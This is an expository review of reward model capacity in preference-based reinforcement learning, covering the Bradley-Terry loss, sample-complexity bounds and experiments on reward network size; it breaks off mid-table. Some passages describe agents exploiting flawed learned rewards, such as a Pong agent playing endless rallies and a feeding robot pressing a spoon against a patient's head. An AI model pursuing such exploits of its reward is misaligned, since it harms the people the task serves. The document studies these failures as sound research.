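# Reward model capacity in preference-based reinforcement learning

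## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the environment, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings. A person who couldn't write that function can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based methods collect such comparisons, fit a function to them (the reward model) and train the agent on its output. *Reward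 Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists comparisons, demonstrations and goal states as the main kinds of feedback from which researchers learn rewards.

A reward model's capacity is the range of reward functions it can represent. The model needs enough capacity to represent the judge's preferences, but a model with a great deal of capacity can fit a few hundred judgements perfectly and still give absurd scores to behaviour that no judge saw. Judgements take human time, so it matters how much capacity a given number of them can support.

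### The training loop

The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. In Christiano and colleagues' training loop, the policy acts in the environment, and a program cuts its behaviour into segments, which are short sequences of states and actions. In their robotics tasks, a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps. The program shows a person two segments as video clips. The person marks one as better, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. A supervised learning step fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The improved policy then produces new behaviour to compare.

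In the online version of this loop, the reward keeps changing while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues handled this by using algorithms that learn only from the newest behaviour, but these need a lot of it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced an algorithm of the same name that needs less. It stores all past experience and recomputes every stored reward each time the reward model changes, so old experience stays usable. It also lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before the first comparison, because a judge has little basis for preferring one clip of random movement over another.

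PEBBLE also learns a Q-function, which gives the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and then follows its policy. The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with high Q-values. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that prediction errors can spread from the reward model to the Q-function and then to the policy.

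Offline methods collect labels and fit the reward model once, rather than in a loop. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) draws random pairs of segments from fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, collects labels for them and fits a reward model. It then uses the model to assign rewards to the recorded states and actions, and trains a policy on this data with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

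One experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows what repeated rounds are good for. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the agent in the game of Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and played endless rallies. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, and the policy moved on to behaviour that the early clips did not cover. (An offline algorithm is less free to wander like this, since it trains only on behaviour already in the dataset.)

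### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To fit a reward to comparisons one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same logic as Elo ratings in chess. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for its sum over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that the judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

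$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Let $y$ be 1 if the judge chose segment 1, 0 if the judge chose segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie. Training adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss small, summed over all comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

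Suppose the model gives one segment a total reward of 1.2 and the other a total of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first segment is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the judge prefers the first, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the judge prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training lowers the first total and raises the second, pushing them toward the opposite order.

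This loss heavily penalizes confident errors. If a judge mislabels a pair whose predicted total rewards differ by 10, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the loss from any one label at about 3 and keeps a single mistake from distorting the whole reward function.

### What a comparison leaves open

The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so a single comparison can't show the model which steps led the judge to prefer one segment. A four-step segment with a total of 1.2 may have earned 0.3 at every step, or nothing for three steps and 1.2 at the last, and the loss in the example is 0.31 either way. Adding 5 to every step of both segments raises the totals to 21.2 and 20.2 but leaves the probability at 0.73. The gradient is also the same for every step in the preferred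 segment. In the example, a small increase in the reward of any one of these steps lowers the loss by 0.27 times that increase.

More comparisons help determine the reward for each step, because similar states appear alongside different ones. In continuous control, though, exactly the same state rarely occurs twice, so the reward model has to generalize across similar states. Which states it treats as similar depends on its capacity and form as much as on the labels. Two networks can fit the same comparisons equally well and still distribute the reward over the steps quite differently.

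Some of this freedom does no harm. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied what remains ambiguous even with infinite data. They treat the ambiguity as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If the use is finding the best policy, even large changes to the reward function can be harmless. Potential shaping, the standard example, gives every state a value Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where γ is the discount factor. The best policies stay the same whatever Φ is.

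Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as episodes never end early. If they can end early, a large positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. Even when the best policy stays the same, the constant changes the Q-function. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 5 per step raises every Q-value by 500 in a task that never ends. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalizing predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, and PEBBLE bounds each reward network's output between −1 and 1.

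Differences between the learned reward and the true reward may even be useful. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained with 1,400 scripted comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers guessed that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success. A reward model can therefore differ from the true reward at most steps and still be good, and the usual test is how much true reward the resulting policy receives.

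### Three meanings of capacity

Capacity can mean the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. A network with 30 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 6,200 parameters. With three layers of 256 units instead, it has about 140,000.

Capacity can also mean the form of the function. A weighted sum of speed and height can express far fewer preferences than a neural network with the same inputs. The default form is a feedforward network, a stack of fully connected layers that scores each state and action separately. The true rewards in Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks were second-degree polynomials of the inputs, so a simpler function would have been enough. They chose the network so that the same method would also work for behaviours, such as backflips, whose reward nobody could write down.

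Reward models also differ in how much history they take as input. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, while a non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier ones. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer processes a whole stretch of steps at once and learns how much weight to give each step when interpreting the others. History can also be included in the current state, as in the Atari games, where Christiano and colleagues fed the reward model the last four frames of the screen.

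These properties seldom change one at a time. Replacing a feedforward network with a transformer usually changes the size, the form and the history together. Kim and colleagues also changed the preference formula to give some steps more weight than others in the sum.

An ensemble adds parameters differently, by training several networks separately and averaging their outputs. The average is steadier than any one network's output, and disagreement between the networks shows which pairs of segments would be most informative to ask about. Christiano and colleagues compared a single network with their ensemble of three, but a single network has no disagreement to measure, so they chose its questions at random. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of using one network from the effect of asking random questions.

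### Efficiency and reliability

Label efficiency is how good a policy becomes for a given number of comparisons, and step efficiency is how good it becomes for a given number of interactions with the environment. Papers often call either one "sample efficiency", and a learning curve can mix the two. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) collected 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps in the main robot-arm experiments of *Residual Reward Models*, so a method that learned faster needed fewer comparisons and fewer steps. They separated the two in a further test by keeping the 500,000 steps and reducing the number of comparisons. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when it received 5 comparisons per round instead of 50, for a total of 500 instead of 5,000.

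Reliability is how consistently a learned reward yields good policies, both across random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) and on behaviour outside the training data. Variation across seeds is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because much of it comes from policy training, whatever the reward model. On one dataset of a hopping robot, Kim and colleagues trained eight policies on a feedforward reward model and got an average score of 58 with a standard deviation of 24. Eight policies trained on the benchmark's own reward averaged 74, with a standard deviation of 41. Because of the variation from policy training, Cao and colleagues report the average of the middle half of ten runs, which protects the comparison from outliers but also hides the runs that went badly. Reliability outside the training data gets less attention, and the main benchmark in the field, B-Pref,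 does not test how well learned rewards work when the dynamics or starting states change.

### Scripted teachers

Most published comparisons come from scripted teachers rather than people. A scripted teacher is a program that knows the true reward of a benchmark task, adds it up over each segment and picks the larger total. It answers immediately and makes the final policy easy to grade, but it is far more consistent than a person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around scripted teachers that each have one human failing. One chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, another flips 10% of its answers, and others skip pairs in which neither segment is good or declare ties when the totals are close. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the first step of a 50-step segment carries less than 1% of the weight of the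 last.

Two algorithms, one of them PEBBLE, did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with wrong ones. Ties and skipped pairs helped on a hard four-legged walking task. More recent methods are also vulnerable to wrong labels. Cao and colleagues ran a baseline called MRN on a button-pressing task where training on the true reward succeeds every time. MRN succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 2% of the time when 15% were wrong.

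How well scripted labels substitute for human ones depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as useful and fully as useful as scripted ones in most of their robotics tasks, and more useful in one, where the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. Kim and colleagues found that human and scripted labels often differed, partly because a script that adds up rewards doesn't account for things like which way the agent is heading. On some tasks, their feedforward and recurrent reward models scored lower with human labels than with scripted ones. A Markovian scripted teacher is therefore an easy test of whether a reward model is sufficient, because the labels come from the kind of function the model can represent.

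### Typical budgets and networks

| Study | Tasks | Teacher | Comparisons | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | People | 700 | 2 layers of 64 units, ensemble of 3 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | People | 5,500 | 4 convolutional layers and 1 layer of 64 units, ensemble of 3 |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Walking and running | Scripted | 400–1,400 | 3 layers of 256 units, ensemble of 3 |
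| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Robot arm | Scripted | 2,500–50,000 | 3 layers of 256 units, ensemble of 3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Mazes, walking, robot arm (offline) | People | 100–1,000 | Feedforward, recurrent and transformer |
| Cao and colleagues | Robot arm | Scripted | 100–5,000 | 3 layers of 256 units, ensemble of 3 |
| Cao and colleagues | Opening a window | People | 400 | 3 layers of 256 units, ensemble of 3 |

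Experiments in simulated control mostly use between about 100 and a few thousand comparisons. The 50,000 in the PEBBLE row was feasible because a script did the labelling. People are slower, but the contractors Christiano and colleagues hired took only 3 to 5 seconds on an average pair, and 5,000 labels required roughly five hours of work.

The usual network has hardly changed since 2021. Cao and colleagues still use PEBBLE's design, with one extra input for the score from a rough reward function that the designer supplies in advance. The PEBBLE experiments do not test whether larger reward models work better, even though the usual size grew from 64 units to 256 between 2017 and 2021. Lee and colleagues used the same three-layer reward network for PEBBLE and for their rerun of the 2017 method, which served as the baseline, so PEBBLE's advantage must come from the exploration phase, the reuse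 of old experience and the choice of questions.

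## How many comparisons a reward class needs

A reward class is the set of all reward functions that a model can represent. The theory is simplest for linear rewards, which have the form θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers that describe a state and action, such as speed and height, and θ holds one weight for each number. The total reward of a segment is the dot product of θ and the segment's summed features. Let x be the first segment's summed features minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry probability that the judge prefers the first segment is 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)), so fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression on x.

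### When a linear reward fits any labels

A linear reward fits a label if θ·x is positive where the judge chose the first segment and negative where the judge chose the second. If there are n ≤ d comparisons and their difference vectors xᵢ are linearly independent, the equations θ·xᵢ = cᵢ have a solution for every choice of cᵢ. When cᵢ is 1 where the judge chose the first segment and −1 where the judge chose the second, the solution fits all the labels. A linear reward can therefore fit any labeling of these comparisons, including a random one.

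Suppose two comparisons have differences in speed and height of (3, 1) and (1, 2). If the judge picks the first segment in the first comparison and the second segment in the second, the weights 0.6 and −0.8 fit both answers. If the judge makes the opposite choices, the weights −0.6 and 0.8 fit both answers. Height lowers the reward in the first case and raises it in the second.

For larger n, Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem (1965) gives the exact number of labellings that a linear reward can fit. It assumes that any d of the difference vectors are linearly independent. Of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, the number that a linear reward can fit is

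$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

Dividing this count by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that a linear reward can fit, which equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The share is 1 up to n = d, falls to exactly one half at n = 2d, and then drops quickly. With 30 features, a linear reward can fit about 99% of the labellings of 45 comparisons, half of the labellings of 60, and fewer than one in a thousand of the labellings of 90.

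A reward model can have many more features than inputs. With 30 inputs, a second-degree polynomial like the true rewards in Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks has 495 weights, excluding the constant. A model with exactly this form could fit almost any labelling of 700 comparisons, so a perfect fit would be very weak evidence that it had learned what the judge wanted.

Neural networks are at least as flexible as linear rewards. If a network's output is a weighted sum of the 256 units in its last hidden layer, and all the earlier layers are frozen at random values, the network is a linear reward with 256 features. It can fit any labels on 256 comparisons if the feature differences are linearly independent. Training the earlier layers too widens the class of rewards the network can represent.

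### Why the loss has no minimum

If the weights θ fit every label, 10θ fits them too, and with a lower loss. Write mᵢ for the size of θ·xᵢ in comparison i. Multiplying the weights by c gives a loss of

$$L(c\,\theta) = \sum_i \ln\left(1 + e^{-c\,m_i}\right)$$

which falls as c rises and approaches zero without ever reaching it. In the speed and height example, the loss per comparison is 0.31 with the original weights, 0.13 with doubled weights and 0.00005 with weights ten times as large. No finite weights minimise this loss. The scale of the learned reward therefore depends on when training stops and on whatever regularisation the designer adds.

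More comparisons don't necessarily give the loss a minimum. If the class contains the true reward and all its positive multiples, it can fit an error-free scripted teacher's labels perfectly, whether there are 100 or 50,000 of them, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as the reward's scale grows. Contradictory answers give the loss a minimum. If a judge sees the same pair ten times and picks the first segment eight times, the best-fitting difference in total reward is ln(8/2), or 1.39. If the judge picks it all ten times, the best-fitting difference is infinite. With the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the loss on a correctly fitted label still falls as the scale grows, but towards 0.05 instead of zero.

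Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so a large scale is often harmless unless the policy has to weigh the reward against something else. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the option's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the judge always prefers A to B, the fitted difference in reward is infinite and the policy drops B entirely, however strong the penalty.

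Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. A judge who prefers A 80% of the time has a 51% chance of picking A in three out of three comparisons. Azar and colleagues thought the problem was worse for methods that fit a policy directly to the comparisons, because in practice a separately trained reward model doesn't push the difference between two rewards toward infinity.

Harm also arises when one part of the reward grows faster than the rest. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. An agent starts in state 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4, and ends in 5 or 6. The step from 4 to 5 has a true reward of 2 but a hypothetical learned reward of 3. This makes the path 1–4–5, which is not in the dataset, look better than 1–3–5, the best path from state 1. In the example's four comparisons,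 the step from 4 to 5 appears only in one path, which wins both of its comparisons, so raising the step's reward always lowers the loss.

### A separate score for every segment

The most flexible reward class is a table with one free score for each whole segment. It can fit any set of labels that contains no cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A), because the segments can be ranked to agree with the labels and their ranks used as scores. It cannot predict anything about a new segment, because no comparison has included that segment. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats such a table as a linear reward in which every option has its own feature. The comparisons determine all the differences between scores only if the graph that links each compared pair is connected.

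Summing rewards over steps removes most of this freedom. With 10 states and 2 actions, a Markovian reward table has 20 entries, while there are up to 20⁵⁰ segments of 50 steps. A judgement about one segment therefore also gives information about every other segment that shares some of its steps.

### The bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted weights θ̂ when the true reward is linear with weights θ\*. They limit the length of the weight vector, which guarantees that the loss has a minimum even when a linear reward fits every label. Up to constants, their result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

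$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat\theta\cdot x_i - \theta^*\cdot x_i\right)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted difference in total reward, over the pairs the judge compared. On the right, n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and C is a fixed constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping the same error with twice as many features takes about twice as many.

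The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the differences in total reward that the class allows. If the largest such difference is M, then γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)). The curve is flat where one segment is far better than the other. The judge almost always prefers the better segment there, so the answers reveal little about how much better it is. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of 1/γ, which is about 5 when M is 1, 150 when M is 5 and 22,000 when M is 10.

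The bound covers only the pairs that were compared, so a policy that relies on the fitted reward can still perform badly. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four actions whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The judge compares the first two actions n − 1 times, and the second and third only once. There is about a 27% chance that the judge prefers the second action to the third in that one comparison. The fitted reward then ranks the first action above the fourth, so a policy that takes the highest-scoring action picks one of the two worst. The expected loss in reward stays above 0.1 however many times the judge compares the first pair. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error on compared pairs shrank as predicted, but the policy still did not perform well.

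Their remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the lowest value it gets under any reward function close to the best fit, then picking the policy with the highest score. In the same example, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Bounds for general classes

Suppose a class of nonlinear rewards contains K functions. A function whose predicted probabilities are typically off by ε has roughly an e^(−nε²) chance of fitting n labels as well as the true reward does. With K such functions, the chance that at least one fits this well is at most K times as large. Bringing this chance below δ takes about ln(K/δ)/ε² comparisons. This number grows only with the logarithm of K, so going from a thousand functions to a million at most doubles it.

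A neural network can represent infinitely many functions, so theorists count groups of similar functions instead. A covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses the closely related bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other, at most ε apart. The bracketing number 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of brackets needed so that the preference probabilities of every reward function in the class lie inside one of them. For rewards that are linear in d features, log 𝒩(ε) grows like d log(1/ε).

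Their method also uses pessimism. If the class contains the true reward and the dynamics of the environment are known, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\,\log\left(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta\right)}{n}}$$

Here J is a policy's expected true total reward, π_tar is any policy we want to match, c is a constant, and κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. C_r is the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the compared behaviour represents the target policy.

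For a network whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, log 𝒩 is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor. With 30 inputs, going from two layers of 64 units to three layers of 256 multiplies the number of parameters by about 23. Under this bound, the same guarantee would require about 23 times as many comparisons, even if coverage stayed the same.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards, but the resulting bound contains a term for how sharply the reward curves as the parameters change, and this term does not vanish even with unlimited data. Any bound on parameters is awkward for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the reward. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting functions, though they note that their method's planning step is computationally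 hard in general.

### The eluder dimension

Covering and bracketing numbers suit a fixed dataset. When the agent chooses new behaviour to compare as it learns, most of the theory uses the eluder dimension. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes it as the number of worst-case mistakes needed to identify an unknown function from the class. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) calls a new pair independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but differ noticeably on the new one. The eluder dimension is then the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it.

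For a linear preference function with d features, the eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. Passing the function's output through a logistic curve multiplies this by the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes. A table of separate segment scores has a dimension of about the number of segments. A large network's dimension can be nearly as large. If the network can raise the reward in one small region of states without changing it elsewhere, the learner can make a new prediction error in each region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

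Chen and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm grows like √K over K rounds. Regret is the total shortfall in the probability of winning a comparison against the best policy, so the average shortfall per round falls like 1/√K. The constant factor is polynomial in the episode length and in a complexity measure that combines the eluder dimension with the logarithm of the covering number. The result holds without the Bradley-Terry model, provided the class contains the true preference function.

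Finding a good policy may take fewer comparisons than learning the reward everywhere. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses comparisons that help identify the best policy. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that the class of optimal value functions, which give the best total reward obtainable from each state, often has a much smaller eluder dimension than the reward class. They report strong offline results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons. Ten comparisons can't determine a network's reward function, so much of the information must come from the recorded behaviour and from how the network generalises. Their proof still assumes a finite eluder dimension for differences in total reward.

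### Coverage and segment length

Coverage depends on the reward class as well as on the data. The coefficient C_r in the bound of Zhan and colleagues is a worst case over all reward functions in the class, so enlarging the class can raise C_r but cannot lower it. More capacity can therefore increase the number of comparisons needed through both log 𝒩 and C_r.

For a class of unrestricted segment scores, coverage depends on how often the target policy's whole trajectories (the full sequences of states and actions in an episode) occur in the data. Suppose the target policy always takes a certain action and the data contain that action half the time, independently at each step. The ratio of the two probabilities is only 2 at each step. But a trajectory of 50 such steps has a probability of 1 under the target policy and 1/2⁵⁰ in the data, a ratio of about 10¹⁵.

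A Markovian reward helps, but Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is still not enough. In a two-step example, the agent goes left or right twice, and the dataset contains only left–right and right–left, with each action occurring half the time at each step. One reward function gives 1 for each move left, and another gives 1 for each move right. Both give each recorded trajectory a total of 1, so the judge is always indifferent, and no number of comparisons between these trajectories can distinguish the two rewards. However, the best policy is left–left under the first reward and right–right under the second.

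Segment length also affects the bounds through M, since longer segments allow larger differences in total reward. Even with PEBBLE's bounded rewards, two 50-step segments can differ by up to 100, which makes the factor 1/γ about 10⁴³. Most real pairs differ by much less, but the proof has to cover the largest difference possible in the class.

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that picks the trajectories itself, favouring pairs whose features differ in directions that earlier pairs covered poorly. For linear rewards, the number of comparisons its guarantee requires grows with the square of d. One factor of d comes from estimating the weights, and the other from making sure that the data cover every direction. The number also grows exponentially with the largest total reward and, if each step has separate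 weights, with the fifth power of the episode length. Comparing single actions instead of trajectories reduces the exponential term, which then depends on how much a single choice can matter, but the judge has to know which action leads to the better future.

### Feedback on whole trajectories

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) ask how much an agent loses when it gets a single score at the end of an episode instead of a reward at every step. If the classes for the reward and the Q-function have about d parameters and contain the true functions, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode and logarithmic factors are omitted. The coverability C_cov measures how well a single, ideally chosen distribution of states and actions could cover every policy under consideration.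 It depends on the environment and the policies, not on the reward class. Chen, Jia and colleagues also extend the algorithm to Bradley-Terry comparisons and prove a similar guarantee.

Learning from feedback on whole trajectories can still take exponentially more episodes than learning from feedback on each step. In one example, the dynamics are known and there are only two steps, each with a reward given by a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of d features. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees the reward at every step, but the number grows exponentially in d if it sees only the total. Sums of linear rewards are still linear, but the sum of two curved functions generally can't be written as one curve applied to one weighted sum. A reward class that is simple for individual steps may therefore be very complex when the learner sees only totals.

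They also show that fitting the reward model first, then exploring optimistically based on that fit, can trap the agent in a region that yields no informative data. In the worst case, the agent never finds a good policy. Their algorithm avoids this by optimising the reward and the Q-function together. PEBBLE and most other practical methods fit the reward model separately, although they don't use the exact exploration rule in this counterexample.

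### Approximation error and estimation error

Most of these guarantees assume that the class contains the true reward. Chen and colleagues relax this. Let ε_app be the largest error, at any state and action, of the best functions in the classes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of their policy after T rounds of H episodes each is at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log\mathcal N}{T}} \;+\; C_{\text{cov}}\,H^2\,\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$$

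where 𝒩 is now the largest covering number among the classes involved. The first term is estimation error, which shrinks with more data and grows with the size of the class. The second is approximation error, which no amount of data removes. Enlarging the class reduces the second term and raises the first.

Suppose the true reward is a second-degree polynomial in 30 inputs. A linear reward has 30 weights to learn and will always be somewhat wrong. The full polynomial has 495 weights and can be exactly right, but with only 100 comparisons it can fit any labels. The linear reward may well give the better policy at 100 comparisons, but the polynomial will overtake it with enough comparisons. The theory does not give that number for a real task, because it depends on constants that nobody has measured.

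The bounds are also far too large to be useful. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1. Yet with 50 steps, an approximation error of only 0.001 makes the second term at least 2.5. If we ignore everything else in it, the first term is the square root of the ratio of parameters to comparisons. With 700 comparisons, this is about 3 for the network with two layers of 64 units and about 14 for the one with three layers of 256. Both values exceed 1, so neither network has a useful guarantee, and the larger network's higher value does not show that it will do worse.

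Yet Christiano and colleagues trained working policies with networks of 64-unit layers and 700 human comparisons. The bounds cover even the worst reward function in the class that fits the labels about as well as the best-fitting one. They do not account for the fact that gradient descent from small random weights finds one particular fit, often a fairly smooth one. Experiments that vary the size of the reward network are therefore needed to determine whether a larger one requires more comparisons in practice.

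## What happens when a feedforward reward network is made larger

Few experiments directly test the effect of a reward network's size, because researchers usually choose one width and depth and then vary the loss, the preference queries or the inputs. The most direct test is in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), where Tien, He and colleagues trained reward networks of several sizes on the same comparisons, then trained policies on the learned rewards. Larger networks often led to worse policies, especially when the dataset was small.

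Causal confusion occurs when a reward model rewards something that accompanied success in the data but was not what the judge cared about. For example, a robot that feeds a patient touches the patient's mouth whenever it succeeds, so a reward model can learn that touching the patient is good. The robot may then press the spoon against the patient's head. Tien and colleagues suspected that capacity might make this worse because Pan and colleagues had found that larger policy networks were often better at exploiting flaws in a hand-written reward. Tien and colleagues varied the size of the reward network instead of the policy network.

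### Tasks, networks and data

The study has three main tasks, all simulated. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food particles to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a hand-written true reward, and a scripted teacher used it to label the comparisons without errors. The reward network takes 13 numbers as input per step in Reacher, 40 in Feeding and 42 in Itch Scratching.

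To get behaviour of varying quality, Tien and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The teacher compared whole trajectories instead of short segments. The small dataset has 40 trajectories, the medium one 120 and the large one 324. Each dataset includes every possible pair, which gives 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons.

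The smallest network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. The next has three layers of 256 units, and the largest has four. With Feeding's 40 inputs, they have about 14,000, 142,000 and 208,000 parameters. The step from the smallest network to the next changes both width and depth, so their effects can't be separated. The step from three layers to four changes only depth.

### Why 52,326 comparisons are not independent

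Since the teacher makes no errors, its 780 labels amount to a ranking of 40 trajectories. The 39 comparisons between neighbours in this ranking imply all the others, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In the large dataset, 323 comparisons imply the remaining 52,003. The large dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the small one, but only about eight times as many trajectories.

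Counting the possible outcomes gives a similar picture. There are 40! ways to rank 40 trajectories, or about 2¹⁵⁹, so the 780 labels carry no more information than 159 independent yes-or-no answers. The 52,326 labels carry no more than about 2,240. (The redundant comparisons still affect the fit, because each adds its own term to the loss.)

This makes the medium dataset much easier to overfit than one would expect from its 7,140 comparisons. Even with its earlier layers frozen, a network with 256 units in its last hidden layer can fit any ranking of up to 257 trajectories, as long as their summed features differ in independent directions. That is enough for the small and medium datasets, but not for the 324 trajectories in the large one. With 64 units, the limit is 65 trajectories, enough for only the small dataset. Training the earlier layers raises both limits, though Tien and colleagues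 used early stopping, which halts training when the loss on held-out comparisons stops improving. On the small datasets for the three tasks, their reward models got between 95% and 98% of the training labels right.

### Results by size

Policies improved steadily with the size of the reward network in only one case, Feeding with the large dataset. In Reacher with the large dataset, performance rose at first but then fell below that of the smallest network. On the small datasets, larger networks seemed to do worse.

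This fits the trade-off between approximation and estimation error fairly well. The true reward in Reacher is the negative distance to the target minus a penalty for large actions, so a small network is enough. Feeding's true reward also depends on where the food ends up, how fast it enters the mouth and how hard the robot presses on the person, so a larger network can help more. But Itch Scratching also has a complicated reward, and larger networks did not consistently help there, even with the large dataset.

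The same study also compared eight models in smaller size steps, from a linear reward to a network with two layers of 256 units, using 2,000 preference comparisons. Size mattered less when the inputs were a few hand-picked ones that correspond closely to the true reward. When Tien and colleagues added ten of the task's ordinary inputs, success rates and true reward generally fell as the models grew. Most steps in this series widen or add only one layer, so the decline does not depend on the large jump from 14,000 to 142,000 parameters.

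The comparisons in this experiment were unusually coarse. Tien and colleagues ranked 120 trajectories and kept only pairs at least 60 places apart. Only 1,830 such pairs exist, so some of the 2,000 comparisons must be repeats. Each comparison is also between a trajectory from the better half and one from the worse half, so no label directly shows which of two good trajectories is better. A large network can rank good trajectories in many more ways than a linear reward can, and the labels do little to narrow down the possible rankings.

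### High accuracy and failed policies

A reward model can predict almost all held-out comparisons correctly and still produce a useless policy. The table shows Tien and colleagues' results for the three main tasks, averaged over three seeds. They trained each policy for a million steps.

| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
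| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
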